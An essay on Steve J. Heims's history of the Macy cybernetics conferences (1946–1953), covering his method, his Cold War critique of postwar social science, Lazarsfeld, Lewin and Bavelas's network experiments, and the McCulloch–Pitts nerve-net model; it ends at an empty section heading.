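# Steve J. Heims's critique of cybernetics and postwar American social science

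## The book, its method and the meetings it describes

In *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), Steve J. Heims, a physicist turned historian, recounts ten conferences held in the United States between 1946 and 1953. Mathematicians, engineers and brain researchers met there with psychologists, psychiatrists and anthropologists, and their discussions produced much of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals, machines and societies. Heims writes mainly about the social scientists. He examines how Cold War politics, foundation money and new machine models of the mind shaped their idea of social science, and he criticizes much of what he finds.

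Heims came to the subject from physics. He recalled in the preface that during the Vietnam War he felt a need for a broader view of the sciences and the direction they had taken since 1945. He began learning about the work being done in departments such as anthropology, biology and psychology, and tried to take seriously the idea that science is a human activity as well as a body of knowledge. Around then he came across the published proceedings of the conferences. Because the participants came from so many disciplines, he thought a history of the meetings would help focus his inquiry, but he soon decided that he was not ready to write about so many people. He first wrote about two of them, in the double biography *John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener* (1980), and then returned to the rest. According to the publisher's note in the Penn Libraries catalogue, he had worked on the history of twentieth-century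 science for two decades by the time the second book came out.

### The Macy conferences

The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation, a charity that supported medical research, paid for the meetings. Frank Fremont-Smith organised them for the foundation, and the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch chaired all ten. The first took place in New York on 8 and 9 March 1946 under the title "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems". The American Society for Cybernetics' *The Macy Conferences*, a chronological summary that draws heavily on Heims, lists twenty-one regular members and one guest for that meeting.

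| Field | Regular members at the first meeting |
|---|---|
| Mathematics, statistics, engineering | Norbert Wiener, John von Neumann, Walter Pitts, Leonard Savage, Julian Bigelow |
| Brain research, physiology, biology | Warren McCulloch, Arturo Rosenblueth, Rafael Lorente de Nó, Ralph Gerard, Gerhardt von Bonin, G. Evelyn Hutchinson |
| Psychology, psychiatry | Kurt Lewin, Heinrich Klüver, Molly Harrower, Lawrence Kubie |
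| Anthropology, sociology, social science | Margaret Mead, Gregory Bateson, Paul Lazarsfeld, Lawrence Frank |
| Philosophy | F. S. C. Northrop |
| Macy Foundation | Frank Fremont-Smith |

Heims's book centres on the eight people in the third and fourth rows and on McCulloch, whose training spanned both sides of the divide. Some of the group, including Mead, Bateson, McCulloch and Rosenblueth, had already met at a smaller gathering in 1942.

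The first meeting paired talks on machines with talks on organisms. Von Neumann explained the state of the art in digital computers, and Lorente de Nó did the same for the physiology of nerves. Wiener then described automatic devices that regulate themselves, and Rosenblueth followed with purposive behaviour. Bateson said that the social sciences needed sound theory. Northrop proposed that one might derive an ethics from science, but hardly anyone was interested, and he rarely spoke at later meetings. Lazarsfeld, a sociologist, suggested a separate session where social theorists could learn about the new ideas. Bateson organised it that September. The sociologists Talcott Parsons and Robert Merton, who never attended any of the ten main conferences, came to hear Wiener and von Neumann.

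The University of Illinois Archives' *The Cybernetics “Thought Collective”* describes the original aim as bridging the disciplines through applied science. In practice, this meant that the engineers and mathematicians did most of the teaching. Wiener and von Neumann told the first meeting that their models would be useful in economics and political science, but neither field had a regular member there to respond.

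### Feedback and circular causality

A thermostat illustrates the title of that first meeting. It measures a room's temperature, switches the heating on when the reading falls below the chosen setting, and switches it off when the reading rises back to the setting. The system's output (heat) returns as input (a temperature reading), which is called feedback. This feedback is negative because it reduces the deviation from the setting. If the wires were crossed so that a warm room turned the heating up, the deviation would grow, and the feedback would be positive.

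When a thermostat controls the heating, causation runs in a circle. The heating changes the temperature and the temperature changes the heating, so there is little point in asking which is the real cause. The members called this circular causality. It also let them talk about goals without mentioning anybody's intentions, since a thermostat pursues a goal of sorts. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had linked feedback to goal-directed behaviour in a 1943 paper. In *Zur Geschichte der Kybernetik*, a survey of the field's history, Müller (2008) treats that paper as one of two founding texts. The other is McCulloch and Pitts's account of nerve nets as logical machinery, also from 1943.

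Wiener and his colleagues settled on the word "cybernetics" in the summer of 1947, after three of the ten conferences had taken place. The meetings took the name only in 1950, for the seventh, at the suggestion of the physicist Heinz von Foerster. "The cybernetics group" is therefore Heims's label, and it makes the regulars sound more like a school than they may have felt at the time. Randall Whitaker, who compiled the Society's history of the meetings, wrote a companion essay against what he called their mythology. Whitaker (2003), in *The Macy Conferences*, doubted that the members had set out to found a field.

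### From publications to conversations

Heims began studying the group as most historians of science would have a generation earlier. He contacted as many participants as he could, collected biographical facts, and read what each person had published as a contribution to progress in that person's discipline. "But it didn't work," he wrote. Much of the social science did not convince him as science "in any traditional sense", and some of it had "only a thin scientific veneer", which was apparently enough to make it acceptable. The manuscript also kept splitting into separate stories, and he put it aside.

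When Heims returned to the book a few years later, historians and sociologists of science had changed their approach, and he thought he had probably absorbed some of the change. He now looked at whole fields instead of individual contributions, and focused on the elite group within each field. These were the researchers whose shared assumptions about what is valid and valuable set the field's priorities and guide its research, including who gets funded and what gets published. The conversations at and around the meetings therefore mattered more to him than the finished papers. He organised the book around dialogue among researchers, and began to see patterns in the material he had gathered.

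The veneer remark explains a good deal about the book that followed. Heims was puzzled that able people had accepted as science work that looked weak to a physicist. A study of elite consensus can solve such a puzzle by showing who vouched for what, and on which assumptions.

The group's choice of new members shows what it valued. Erik Erikson, the psychoanalyst of childhood, spoke at the third conference in March 1947. Bateson and Hutchinson wanted him as a regular member, but others in the group found his approach insufficiently rigorous and blocked him. Von Foerster gave a talk on memory at the sixth conference, in 1949, to a polite reception, and the group admitted him and made him editor of its proceedings. A reader could not learn of this difference in treatment, or the standard behind it, from either man's published articles. The elite's gatekeeping explains only part of Erikson's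 absence, however, because he was himself uncomfortable with the group's interest in machines.

Heims's method of studying elites cannot establish whether a theory is true. At the sixth conference, the members discussed a message from von Neumann, who had calculated that the brain has too few neurons to account for human abilities, so something further, perhaps the chemistry inside each neuron, must contribute. The physiologists liked the idea, but McCulloch, whose own model was at stake, did not. The debate ended when Pitts showed that the calculation was invalid. A historian of elites can explain who welcomed von Neumann's conclusion and why it suited them, but has to check the arithmetic to know whether Pitts was right. The way Heims arrived at his method creates a related problem. If consensus among leading people decided what counted as good social science in 1950, that alone does not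 make the social science bad, because physicists also have elites, shared assumptions and friends on grant committees, and consensus among their leaders decided what counted as good physics. Heims needs other grounds for his low opinion of some of the work.

Conversation at the meetings also cannot show how far an idea spread. Parsons and Merton both attended the session of September 1946 and later used ideas about systems in their sociology. To connect the two facts, a historian would have to follow letters, drafts and citations for years afterwards and rule out other routes by which the same ideas could have reached them, such as Wiener's own *Cybernetics*, which became an unexpected bestseller after 1948. Whitaker doubted that social science had needed the conferences to pick up these ideas. Heims promised concrete accounts of the process of science only at those points in the book "where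 I had the data".

Heims warned that he was an outsider to sociology, psychology, economics, psychiatry and anthropology, having never practised any of them. He thought an outsider could be useful because he does not share a discipline's premises, and cited Alexis de Tocqueville, the Frenchman who wrote about America. Being an outsider also meant glossing over many details and technical points, although he consulted specialists to avoid the worst misunderstandings. He largely left out the engineers, biologists and mathematicians, and covered only part of the story. He cared about what his subjects had found interesting and important in their own day, whatever later scholars might think of it. The American Society for Cybernetics relied heavily on him but complained that he had not given a uniformly detailed account of the meetings.

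### The record of the talk

Heims's history relies on records of conversation, but nobody properly wrote down the discussions at the first five of the ten Macy conferences. The foundation published transactions only for the last five, from March 1949 onward, and the fifth of those volumes omits the discussion. Hans-Lukas Teuber, a psychologist and assistant editor, thought the final meeting so empty that he threatened to resign if the proceedings appeared, so the editors compromised by printing only the papers. By the Society's account, full discussions were published for four of the ten meetings.

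The gap in the published record is awkward for Heims. Three of the eight social scientists present at the start were gone before the record begins: Lewin died shortly before the third conference, Harrower had resigned by the sixth, and Lazarsfeld missed the sixth and then dropped out. (The Society cautions that its list of departures includes only those that earlier authors happened to note.) The record also begins too late to cover the September session with Parsons and Merton or the Gestalt psychologist Wolfgang Köhler's stormy visit to the fourth conference. Wiener appears in only two of the volumes, and von Neumann in one at most.

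The sources for the early meetings are thinner and less direct. McCulloch wrote a summary of the first three meetings after the third and sent it to the members. It is still the main record of them, because attempts at recording left only fragments and Mead took notes in a private shorthand that nobody else can read. McCulloch was a party to many of the disputes he summarised, and he is one of the people Heims judges most closely. Some other papers survive, including *Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation Meeting #5*, a 77-page folder from 1947 and 1948 in McCulloch's files at the American Philosophical Society.

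Heims filled in the rest from the participants' writings, biographical material and conversations with the survivors, sometimes decades later. The geneticist Max Delbrück, whom von Neumann had hoped to recruit, came to the fifth conference in 1948 and never returned. He told Heims that the conference had been "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". Delbrück was speaking in the 1960s, and the Society suggests that his displeasure may have grown over the years. The organizers had also devoted the first day to language, a subject far from genetics. His remark is good evidence that a distinguished outsider disliked what he heard, but it doesn't help establish what the others said that day.

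### Reception and the second title

Reviewers in several fields covered the book within about a year. N. Katherine Hayles, who later wrote her own history of cybernetics, *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), reviewed it for *History of the Human Sciences* in *Trusting the Material* (Hayles, 1992). Tweedale (1992), in *Steve J. Heims, The Cybernetics Group*, assessed it for historians of science, Peter Ostwald reviewed it for the *Bulletin of the History of Medicine*, and R. V. Jones reviewed it for *New Scientist*. About fifteen years later, Müller credited Heims with the first extensive account of the American history of cybernetics. Müller wrote that before Heims, nobody had adequately described the key role of the ten conferences, and few public libraries, especially in Europe, held the published volumes.

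In 1993 MIT Press reissued the book in paperback as *Constructing a Social Science for Postwar America*, with the old title as part of the subtitle, according to *Steve Joshua Heims* (dusan, 2017) on the online archive Monoskop. The new title adds a claim about the people named in the old one, that they were building a social science to suit a particular country at a particular time. Heims had been more modest in the preface, where he called the book one person's interpretation of portions of a conference series.

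Müller thought that the published texts only partly support the larger claim. He argued that the members spent far more time testing, securing and extending their own theoretical tools than working on any concrete design for society. The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy sorted the discussions at all ten conferences by topic, and his count supports Müller's point. He assigned seventeen units of discussion to the logical machine as a model of brain and computer, eleven to human and social communication, six of which dealt with language, and seven to neurosis and mental illness. Müller's objection does rely on volumes that begin in 1949, after Lewin and Lazarsfeld had gone, and Dupuy admitted that the categories were his own. Still, the transactions consist mostly of arguments about nerve cells, words and machines rather than plans for postwar America. If the new title is right, it has to be because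 of the assumptions behind those arguments and the pressures on the people who made them.

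## How the Cold War narrowed social science, according to Heims

Heims thought that politics had helped to decide what American social scientists studied after 1945 and how they studied it. In the preface to *The Cybernetics Group*, he counted "the height of the Cold War" among the background conditions that sometimes pushed into the foreground and influenced the scientific work. His argument has four steps:

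1. Anti-communist pressure made open political analysis risky for American social scientists.
2. Foundations, and the elite group in each field, favoured work that looked neutral and scientific.
3. The language of cybernetics (feedback, information, communication) gave social research that look.
4. Social scientists therefore recast questions about power and class as questions about communication, adjustment or mental health.

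Heims did not set out his case in this form, and some of the words now used for it are not his. He wrote of elite groups and a scientific veneer. The publisher's description, which dusan reproduced, refers to "a mixture of postwar confidence and cold-war paranoia". Neither text contains "depoliticized" or "technocratic", which are later readers' words. A writer in the History of Anthropology Review, for example, described officers at the Macy and Rockefeller foundations as wanting "technical (and technocratic) knowledge". Calling a science technocratic is a more serious charge than saying it has a veneer, because a technocratic science takes decisions away from citizens, while a veneer is a fault in the science itself. Some of Heims's chapter titles do point towards the more serious charge, such as "The Macy Foundation and Worldwide Mental Health" and "Lazarsfeld, Lewin, and Political Conditions".

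### Fear, money and the look of science

Few historians doubt that the pressure existed. Between 1948 and the mid-1950s, legislative committees questioned professors about their own and their friends' politics, and some states demanded loyalty oaths. For *The Academic Mind* (1958), Paul Lazarsfeld, one of the people Heims studied, and Wagner Thielens surveyed 2,451 social scientists at 165 colleges about the effects. Nearly half showed some apprehension.

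An apprehensive professor may still study what he likes, though, and the American Society for Cybernetics' chronology doesn't mention anyone at the Macy meetings dropping a subject out of fear. The closest it comes is McCulloch's complaint, when he opened the ninth conference in 1952, that growing secrecy kept von Neumann and the psychologist Alex Bavelas from discussing some of their projects. The Society took this as a sign of the oppressive McCarthy years. But governments impose secrecy on researchers they trust, and a secret contract gives a scholar a reason to choose a subject rather than avoid it for fear of a committee.

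Historians of "Cold War social science" disagree about how far either pressure determined what researchers concluded. Joel Isaac and David Engerman, among others, have urged their colleagues to consider the longer histories of the disciplines and the Second World War before attributing everything that followed to the Cold War. In *Critically Rethinking Cold War Social Science*, Schrader answered a colleague who saw the debate as being about "the culpability of individual social scientists" whose work the defence and intelligence agencies had paid for or found useful. Schrader accepted this as part of the story, but added that historians had taken up the subject while the Pentagon was again trying to use social science. Heims, who began his inquiry during the Vietnam War, also wrote with his own time in mind. His argument doesn't depend on individuals being culpable, however, because shared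 assumptions can narrow a field without anybody intending it.

The demand for neutral-looking work is easier to document, but it is older than the Cold War. Geoghegan (2012), in *The Cybernetic Apparatus*, traced it to the nineteenth century, when American liberals hoped that better communications would overcome regional, ethnic and economic differences. The Rockefeller Foundation and its affiliates built research programmes on similar hopes from the 1910s to the 1940s. Before cybernetics emerged, their officers already saw technical instruments as neutral ground where people who disagreed could work together. Geoghegan took part of this diagnosis from the German political theorist Carl Schmitt, who thought that liberals turned to technology to escape political conflict because it seemed to serve everyone alike. Schmitt opposed liberalism and later joined the Nazi party, so his diagnosis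 is also a polemic, but the foundation programmes are well documented.

Geoghegan's later book, *Code* (2023), connects these interwar hopes of delivering social welfare through "neutral" techniques with research in the Second World War and the Cold War. In a forum on the book with Babintseva and others, the sociologist Martha Lampland thought that he had left out much of the interwar background, namely scientific management, the rationalization movement and applied psychology. Her correction places the origins more in industry and less in government. Geoghegan's history supports Heims's account of what the foundations wanted but weakens his explanation of their motives, because Rockefeller officers already favoured impersonal, technical research in 1930, well before McCarthyism.

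The Macy Foundation also had less of a plan for social science than the argument suggests. According to *The Coalescence of Cybernetics*, another part of the American Society for Cybernetics' history, Fremont-Smith first intended the 1946 meeting for biologists, neurophysiologists and mathematicians, and added social scientists on Bateson's advice. Some of the social scientists came because they wanted what the engineers had.

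Some members distrusted the attraction, and two of their remarks fit Heims's idea of a veneer. In 1950 the physiologist Ralph Gerard complained of inflated claims for cybernetics and warned against relying on mathematical models that nobody could test by observation. Two years later the engineer Julian Bigelow chided the social scientists for giving in to a fascination with mathematics.

The historian Ronald Kline, however, argued in 2020 that social scientists had no single cybernetics to borrow from. He compared Bateson's work with the cybernetic models of four other prominent social scientists: Herbert Simon, George Miller, Karl Deutsch and Talcott Parsons. In his view, the effect of cybernetics on a field depended on which model a researcher chose. Deutsch, a political scientist, still wrote about politics after adopting the language of cybernetics, but in *The Nerves of Government* (1963)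 he proposed looking at government less as a problem of power than as a problem of steering, which he treated as a matter of communication. This is very close to the substitution Heims objected to. Kline's evidence rules out a uniform effect on the social sciences, but cybernetics could still have affected several of them in the same way.

Müller objects that, judging by the published transactions, the members made little use of their new language for social design. He grants that the choice of basic social themes, such as language and communication, was central to the group's productivity. A defender of Heims can reply that a depoliticized social science would look like this, with a great deal about communication and very little about who governs. (Pitts did present a formal model of hierarchy in 1948, but it described the pecking order of chickens.) But if both the presence and the absence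 of plans for society would support Heims, the transactions cannot test his claim. It is more useful to follow particular people over time and see when and why their political questions changed.

### Society as a patient

Lawrence Frank, a senior executive of the Macy Foundation in the late 1930s, published the essay "Society as the Patient" in 1936. He thought the culture as a whole was sick, and that crime, family breakdown and mental disorder were symptoms. The idea was humane, since it replaced blame with help. It also changed whose opinion counted. When workers and owners disagree about wages, each side has interests and a case to argue. If their quarrel is a symptom, someone with the right training has to diagnose it, and what the two sides say becomes evidence for the diagnosis.

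Frank had taken an interest in homeostasis, the physiologist Walter Cannon's term for the way a body keeps its temperature or blood sugar steady. Fremont-Smith, whose career Frank had fostered, helped start an informal group that discussed the same concept around 1930. Negative feedback later supplied a general mechanism for this steadiness, which helps explain why a medical charity took to cybernetics. Applying the concept to a society is a problem because citizens do not agree on a healthy distribution of wealth the way doctors agree on a healthy body temperature. Anyone who tries to keep a society healthy has to decide what counts as healthy, and that decision is political even if a doctor makes it.

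Fremont-Smith applied the medical view to international affairs. He helped found the World Federation for Mental Health at a congress in London in 1948, and Frank and Mead both worked for the movement. Its supporters hoped that psychiatrists and social scientists could reduce the tensions that lead to war. Heims's last step is well supported here, because the movement did treat conflicts between states as problems of mental health. Frank's career also illustrates what Heims meant by an elite group, since he spent years distributing foundation money and advancing other people's careers.

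Fear explains much less of this case. Frank had published the central idea a decade before the first Macy conference, during the Depression, when many American intellectuals discussed class openly. The 1948 London congress also took "world citizenship" as one of its themes, and an American who wanted to avoid suspicion could have chosen a safer subject.

### Lazarsfeld's route from socialism to surveys

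Lazarsfeld came from a professional family active in Viennese politics, according to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024). He grew up in the new Austrian republic, when many of his friends thought a planned socialist society was within reach, and he was already doing social research as a young socialist. With Marie Jahoda and Hans Zeisel, he studied Marienthal, a village whose only factory had closed. They found that long unemployment left most people resigned rather than rebellious, contrary to the expectation that misery would produce a revolution.

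Lazarsfeld went to the United States in 1933 on a Rockefeller fellowship and stayed after the Austrian government crushed the Social Democrats the following year. From 1937 he directed a Rockefeller-funded study of radio, which grew into the Bureau of Applied Social Research at Columbia University. The Bureau studied listeners, voters and shoppers, and worked for commercial clients as well as foundations. Many of its sponsors wanted to know what persuades individuals, whereas Lazarsfeld's earlier research at Marienthal had examined what unemployment does to a working-class community.

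Lazarsfeld traced his interest in the psychology of individual choice to Vienna, though it resembles the narrowing that Heims described. He wrote that a fighting revolution needs economics, a victorious one needs engineers, and a defeated one needs psychology. He also recalled noticing in Vienna that voting socialist and buying soap raised the same problem of method. The defeat of the Austrian left, rather than the American Red Scare, turned him towards psychology. Cybernetics also played little part, since he had his statistical methods before he met Wiener and he left the Macy meetings early.

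Pooley (2023), in *The Plasticity of Social Knowledge*, examined Lazarsfeld's communication research from 1937 to 1952, from the Depression through the war into the Cold War. He found that the Bureau kept presenting much the same results, on how the media and personal contacts together shape opinion, in very different settings. If so, political conditions affected the uses of the research more than its results. The sponsors seem to have mattered more than the committees. Surveys did not always take the politics out of a subject, since Lazarsfeld used one to study what McCarthyism had done to American professors.

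### From Lewin's clubs to Bavelas's networks

Kurt Lewin, a refugee from Nazi Germany, began with openly political questions about how people come to accept a dictator and whether they can learn to do without one. He taught in Berlin until Hitler came to power in 1933, then emigrated and took a post in Iowa in 1935, as the encyclopedia entry *Kurt Lewin* recounts. In 1938 he and Ronald Lippitt started to compare ways of leading a group by forming small clubs of ten-year-old boys, who made masks and did other craft work under an adult. An autocratic leader dictated each step and decided who worked with whom, while a democratic leader let the boys discuss the work and choose. Lewin's team later added a laissez-faire leader, who mostly stayed out of the way. The boys under autocratic leaders tended to become either aggressive or apathetic, and they did less work when the leader left the room,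 while the democratic clubs carried on.

Bavelas, Lewin's student, joined the Macy group in 1948, the year after Lewin's death. He shifted from studying how leaders behave to studying the channels through which members of a group communicate. Bavelas's student Harold Leavitt published the best-known experiment of this kind in 1951. Leavitt seated five men around a table with partitions between them, so that they could communicate only by passing notes through slots. Each man had a card showing five of six possible symbols, and the group had to identify the only symbol that appeared on all five cards. Leavitt tested a hundred male students in twenty groups, gave each group fifteen such problems, and varied only which slots were open.

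Bavelas described each man's position by its centrality. A man's sum is the number of links on the shortest path from him to each of the other four, added together. His centrality is the total of all five men's sums divided by his own. In the wheel, the man at the hub is one link from each of the others, so his sum is 4. A man on the rim is one link from the hub and two from each of the other three, so his sum is 7. The total is 4 + (4 × 7) = 32, so the hub has a centrality of 32 ÷ 4 = 8.0 and each rim position has a centrality of 32 ÷ 7, or about 4.6.

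| Network | Open channels | Highest and lowest centrality | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Each man to two neighbours | 5.0 and 5.0 | Most errors and most messages; most satisfied members |
| Chain | Five men in a line | 6.7 and 4.0 | Mostly between circle and wheel |
| Y | A line with a fork at one end | 7.2 and 4.0 | Fewest errors |
| Wheel | Four men to one at the hub | 8.0 and 4.6 | Fastest at its best; least satisfied members |

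Average solving times differed little, and the wheel's speed advantage showed mainly in each group's fastest trial. Men in peripheral positions enjoyed the work least. Almost everyone in the wheel named the man at the hub as the leader, whereas men in the circle made no consistent choice. In a later experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, researchers replaced the symbols with mottled marbles whose colours were hard to describe. The circle groups gradually agreed on names for the colours and made fewer mistakes, but the wheel groups improved much less.

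These experiments showed, as Lewin's experiments with clubs could not, that a person's position in a network can give him power. The man at the hub became the leader without being a bully or even wanting the job, because the others could get the answer only through him. Lewin had varied how leaders behaved but had not examined the communication channels.

But the new design left out conflict. Leavitt's five men all wanted the same thing, and every problem had one right answer. Nobody could gain from another man's mistake or vote to open another slot. Here the difference between democracy and autocracy was only a trade-off between morale and speed, which a manager could settle without consulting the men on the rim.

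Heims called his chapter on this change "Gestalten Go to Bits", a pun on the unit of information. Lewin had treated the group as a Gestalt, a whole with properties of its own, while Bavelas described it as a set of links and messages. The American Society for Cybernetics also reports that Bavelas arrived as a follower of Lewin's and Köhler's Gestalt approach, and that by the time he presented his experiments in 1951 he had begun to replace its vaguer concepts with ones modelled on information theory. The discussion that followed covered game theory, extrasensory perception and people's anxiety about automatic machines, but democracy does not appear in the Society's summary of it.

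But Lewin himself had started turning democracy into a technique. In 1942 he and Mead worked on a study for the wartime Committee on Food Habits, which wanted housewives to serve offal in case better meat ran short. Some women heard a lecture, while others discussed the matter in a group and reached a decision, although the committee had already chosen the answer. Only 3 percent of the women who heard the lecture later served a kind of offal they had never served before, compared with 32 percent of those in the discussion groups.

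Knobloch (2021), in *Feedback, Sozialkybernetik, Democratic Social Engineering*, finds Lewin's method of changing groups highly manipulative by today's standards. The leader unsettles a group's habits, then guides it to new ones and stabilises them. Lewin also adapted the word "feedback" to this work. In a 1976 interview that the History of Anthropology Review quotes, Mead and Bateson complained that he had taken it to mean telling a group afterwards what had happened in it. Knobloch sees eagerness behind Lewin's work rather than timidity, describing a man with early socialist leanings who took up a science that promised to be effective, in a country at war with fascism. Lewin died in February 1947, a month before President Truman ordered loyalty checks on federal employees.

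## McCulloch's model of the mind and what Heims thought it left out

Warren McCulloch hoped to explain a mind by describing its network of nerve cells, much as Bavelas reduced a group to its channels of communication. In 1975, Heims published an article on the behavioural sciences' encounter with new analogies between machines and organisms. His 1991 book, according to the publisher's description, paid special attention to two "iconoclastic figures", McCulloch and Bateson.

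### How the net works

In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943), McCulloch and Pitts modeled the neuron as a simple unit that either fires or stays silent, with fixed connections to other units. Time passes in steps, each as long as the delay at a synapse, the junction between two neurons. Some inputs excite the unit and others inhibit it. The unit fires if, one step earlier, the number of active excitatory inputs reached a fixed threshold and no inhibitory input was active.

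With two inputs, A and B, one unit can carry out any of three logical operations (1 means firing, 0 means silent):

| A | B | A or B: threshold 1 | A and B: threshold 2 | A but not B: threshold 1, B inhibits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first row contains only zeros because a unit that receives no excitation cannot fire. A net therefore cannot signal "neither A nor B" unless another unit fires constantly, a limit that McCulloch and Pitts stated exactly.

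They combined such units to explain an illusion. A cold object that touches the skin for a moment feels hot, while one that stays there feels cold from the start. In their net, the neuron for cold fires only if the cold receptor has fired on two successive steps. The neuron for heat fires if the heat receptor has fired, or if the cold receptor fired on one step and was silent on the next. A touch lasting one step therefore produces heat and no cold, and a touch lasting two steps produces cold first. The model is precise enough for a reader to work out a result they did not mention, which is that a long touch should end with a brief feeling of heat after the object has gone.

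A loop gives the net a memory. Suppose a unit with threshold 1 receives excitation from A and from its own output. Once A fires, the unit fires on the next step, and its output then keeps it firing until an inhibitory input stops it. Anyone who finds the unit firing at step 50 can tell that A fired earlier, but not whether it fired at step 3 or step 40.

### From the net to the mind

McCulloch reasoned that because nets of this kind can realize any precisely stated logical function, and the brain resembles such a net, the mind can be explained as what the net does. McCulloch and Pitts wrote that a specification of the net would give psychology "all that could be achieved in that field". The historian Lily Kay considered their use of binary logic to understand mental activity one of the paper's major leaps.

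The mathematics is sound, but it is easy to exaggerate what it proves. McCulloch and Pitts said only that nets equipped with a tape and the means to read it could compute anything a Turing machine (an abstract computer with an unlimited tape for its notes) can. A net without them can compute some of the same numbers, but not all. Piccinini (2004) corrected the common belief that McCulloch and Pitts had shown the nets alone could match a Turing machine.

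The theorem also covers only what someone can state precisely. In 1948 von Neumann pointed out that nobody knew how to list everything a person can recognize as a triangle. He suspected that the simplest complete description of such an ability might be the wiring of the visual brain itself. If so, the theorem guarantees that a suitable net exists but does not help a psychologist find it.

The net resembled the brain less closely than the conclusion required. McCulloch and Pitts knew that a real neuron's threshold varies continuously with its chemistry and that learning alters the brain. They proved that a fictitious net with fixed wiring and loops could behave in the same way, but added that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They noted that real learning survives sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma. A signal that has to keep circulating could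 hardly survive these. By the end of the 1950s, many physiologists regarded the single nerve cell as a complex processor in its own right.

The weakest step in McCulloch's argument is from "could be produced this way" to "is produced this way". McCulloch and Pitts proved that indefinitely many different nets can realize the same function, and concluded that nobody can infer the net from behaviour. So although a net that recognizes squares shows that the task requires nothing immaterial, which was worth showing in 1943, finding out how people recognize squares requires examining the brain.

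McCulloch's model also has difficulty accounting for meaning. In *Machines That Think and Want*, McCulloch called the nerve signal "the least event that can be true or false". His example of a false signal is the light a person sees when pressing on an eyeball. But the same nerve fibre could fire in the same way when real light reaches the eye, with only the cause outside the brain being different. Someone with a complete description of the net therefore could not tell which of its signals were true.

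### Heims on the thinker and the chairman

In *Cybernetics*, a review of a later edition of the conference transactions, Fredrikzon (2021) called Heims "ultimately very critical". By Fredrikzon's account, Heims thought cybernetics had distorted and oversimplified areas where it lacked the tools for a lasting contribution. This differs from the complaint about a scientific veneer, which does not fit McCulloch, because he and Pitts had proved theorems and stated most of their limits themselves. Heims's chapter title "Logic Clarifying and Logic Obscuring" allows for both the rigor and the distortion. The publisher's description also credits McCulloch and Bateson with ideas about mind, brain and holism that were "enjoying renewal" in 1991, even though the book is very critical of the movement McCulloch led.

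McCulloch's enthusiasm mattered more because he was chairman. In a joint 1976 interview with Bateson, Mead remembered him as autocratic and said he had told Gerard to wait a year before speaking. Bateson recalled that McCulloch had planned how the conversation should develop over several years, but thought him a good chairman because he knew what he was trying to do. A chairman with a plan can keep twenty specialists from talking past one another, but he can also decide which objections they hear before they have settled on a model, and McCulloch's own model was under discussion.

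### Köhler's visit

McCulloch did give Köhler, the leading critic of that model, a hearing. At the first conference, Heinrich Klüver had said that psychology lacked a good account of how the brain perceives form. A tune remains the same tune in a higher key, for example, although every note has changed. Gestalt psychologists had built their school on such cases, and participants in the special session of September 1946 asked the main group to clarify "Gestalt" and "field". The members tried at the second conference but could not agree on either word. Harrower declined to explain "field" because her teacher, Kurt Koffka, had held different views from Köhler. According to the American Society for Cybernetics, Bateson and Northrop both told McCulloch they doubted that Köhler should get so much attention. Bateson feared that psychologists would bring their private quarrels to the meetings, and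 Northrop wanted to concentrate on mathematics and neurophysiology. McCulloch went ahead anyway. After Lewin's death, Köhler cancelled his first appearance, planned for March 1947, and came that October instead.

Köhler held a principle called isomorphism. Luchins quotes Koffka's version, that "characteristic aspects of the physiological processes are also characteristic aspects of the conscious processes". By this principle, if a person sees a shape as a whole, the brain process must also be a whole. Köhler took his model from physics. When someone adds electric charge to one spot on a metal body, the charge rearranges itself over the entire surface, so nobody can work out the result one spot at a time. He thought a visible figure set up electric currents in the brain tissue, which spread and interacted in a similar way.

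Pitts and McCulloch told Köhler that this was theory without an empirical basis. A long argument followed over whether the brain works with continuous quantities, as Köhler's currents required, or with separate all-or-nothing signals. Harrower and Hans-Lukas Teuber, a guest, were disappointed by the way the group received Köhler. Harrower threatened to resign, but others talked her out of it for the time being.

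The criticism was unfair. In 1944 Köhler and Hans Wallach had published experiments in which people stared at a figure for some time and then saw a second figure close to where the first had been. The second figure seemed to move away from that place. Köhler and Wallach argued that the currents produced by the first figure had altered the brain tissue and so diverted the currents produced by the second. Other explanations were possible, but the experiments were evidence for Köhler's theory, and nobody had yet traced a circuit in the brain that worked like the nets McCulloch and Pitts described in 1943.

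Pitts and McCulloch published a rival answer to Klüver's question in 1947. A net could produce many shifted or enlarged versions of a figure, measure some property of each, and average the results. The average would stay the same wherever the figure appeared and whatever its size. This was ingenious, and it explained recognition without fields. But it left out what Köhler had treated as his main clue to the process in the brain, which was how a figure looks to the person seeing it. In a net, one unit can affect another only through a connection, and the activity that stands for a square need not resemble a square, so the figure's appearance reveals little about that process.

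Experiments cast doubt on Köhler's currents. In 1951 Karl Lashley and two colleagues laid strips of gold foil on one monkey's visual cortex and put gold pins into another's, to short-circuit any currents there. Both animals could still tell visual patterns apart. A few years later Roger Sperry and his colleagues inserted metal wires or insulating plates of mica into the visual cortex of cats, with little effect on their perception of patterns. Köhler disputed the tests, but few physiologists took up his theory. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported that single cells in the cat's visual cortex responded to bars of light at particular angles, which fit McCulloch's nerve nets much more easily than Köhler's fields.

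Köhler's broader idea held up better. The National Academies' *Biographical Memoirs* (2002) credit him with anticipating self-organizing systems, parallel networks and attractor states, the stable patterns into which a system settles. They also call it unfortunate that most of the scientists who developed these concepts in the 1980s and 1990s hardly knew this part of his work. John Hopfield's 1982 network has attractor states even though its units are all-or-nothing, much like those of McCulloch and Pitts. When someone supplies part of a stored pattern, the units keep adjusting to one another until the whole pattern appears. The 1947 argument had combined two separate questions, whether perception depends on organized wholes and whether nerve signals are continuous, so Köhler could be right about the first even if McCulloch was right about the second.

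### The quarrel with Kubie

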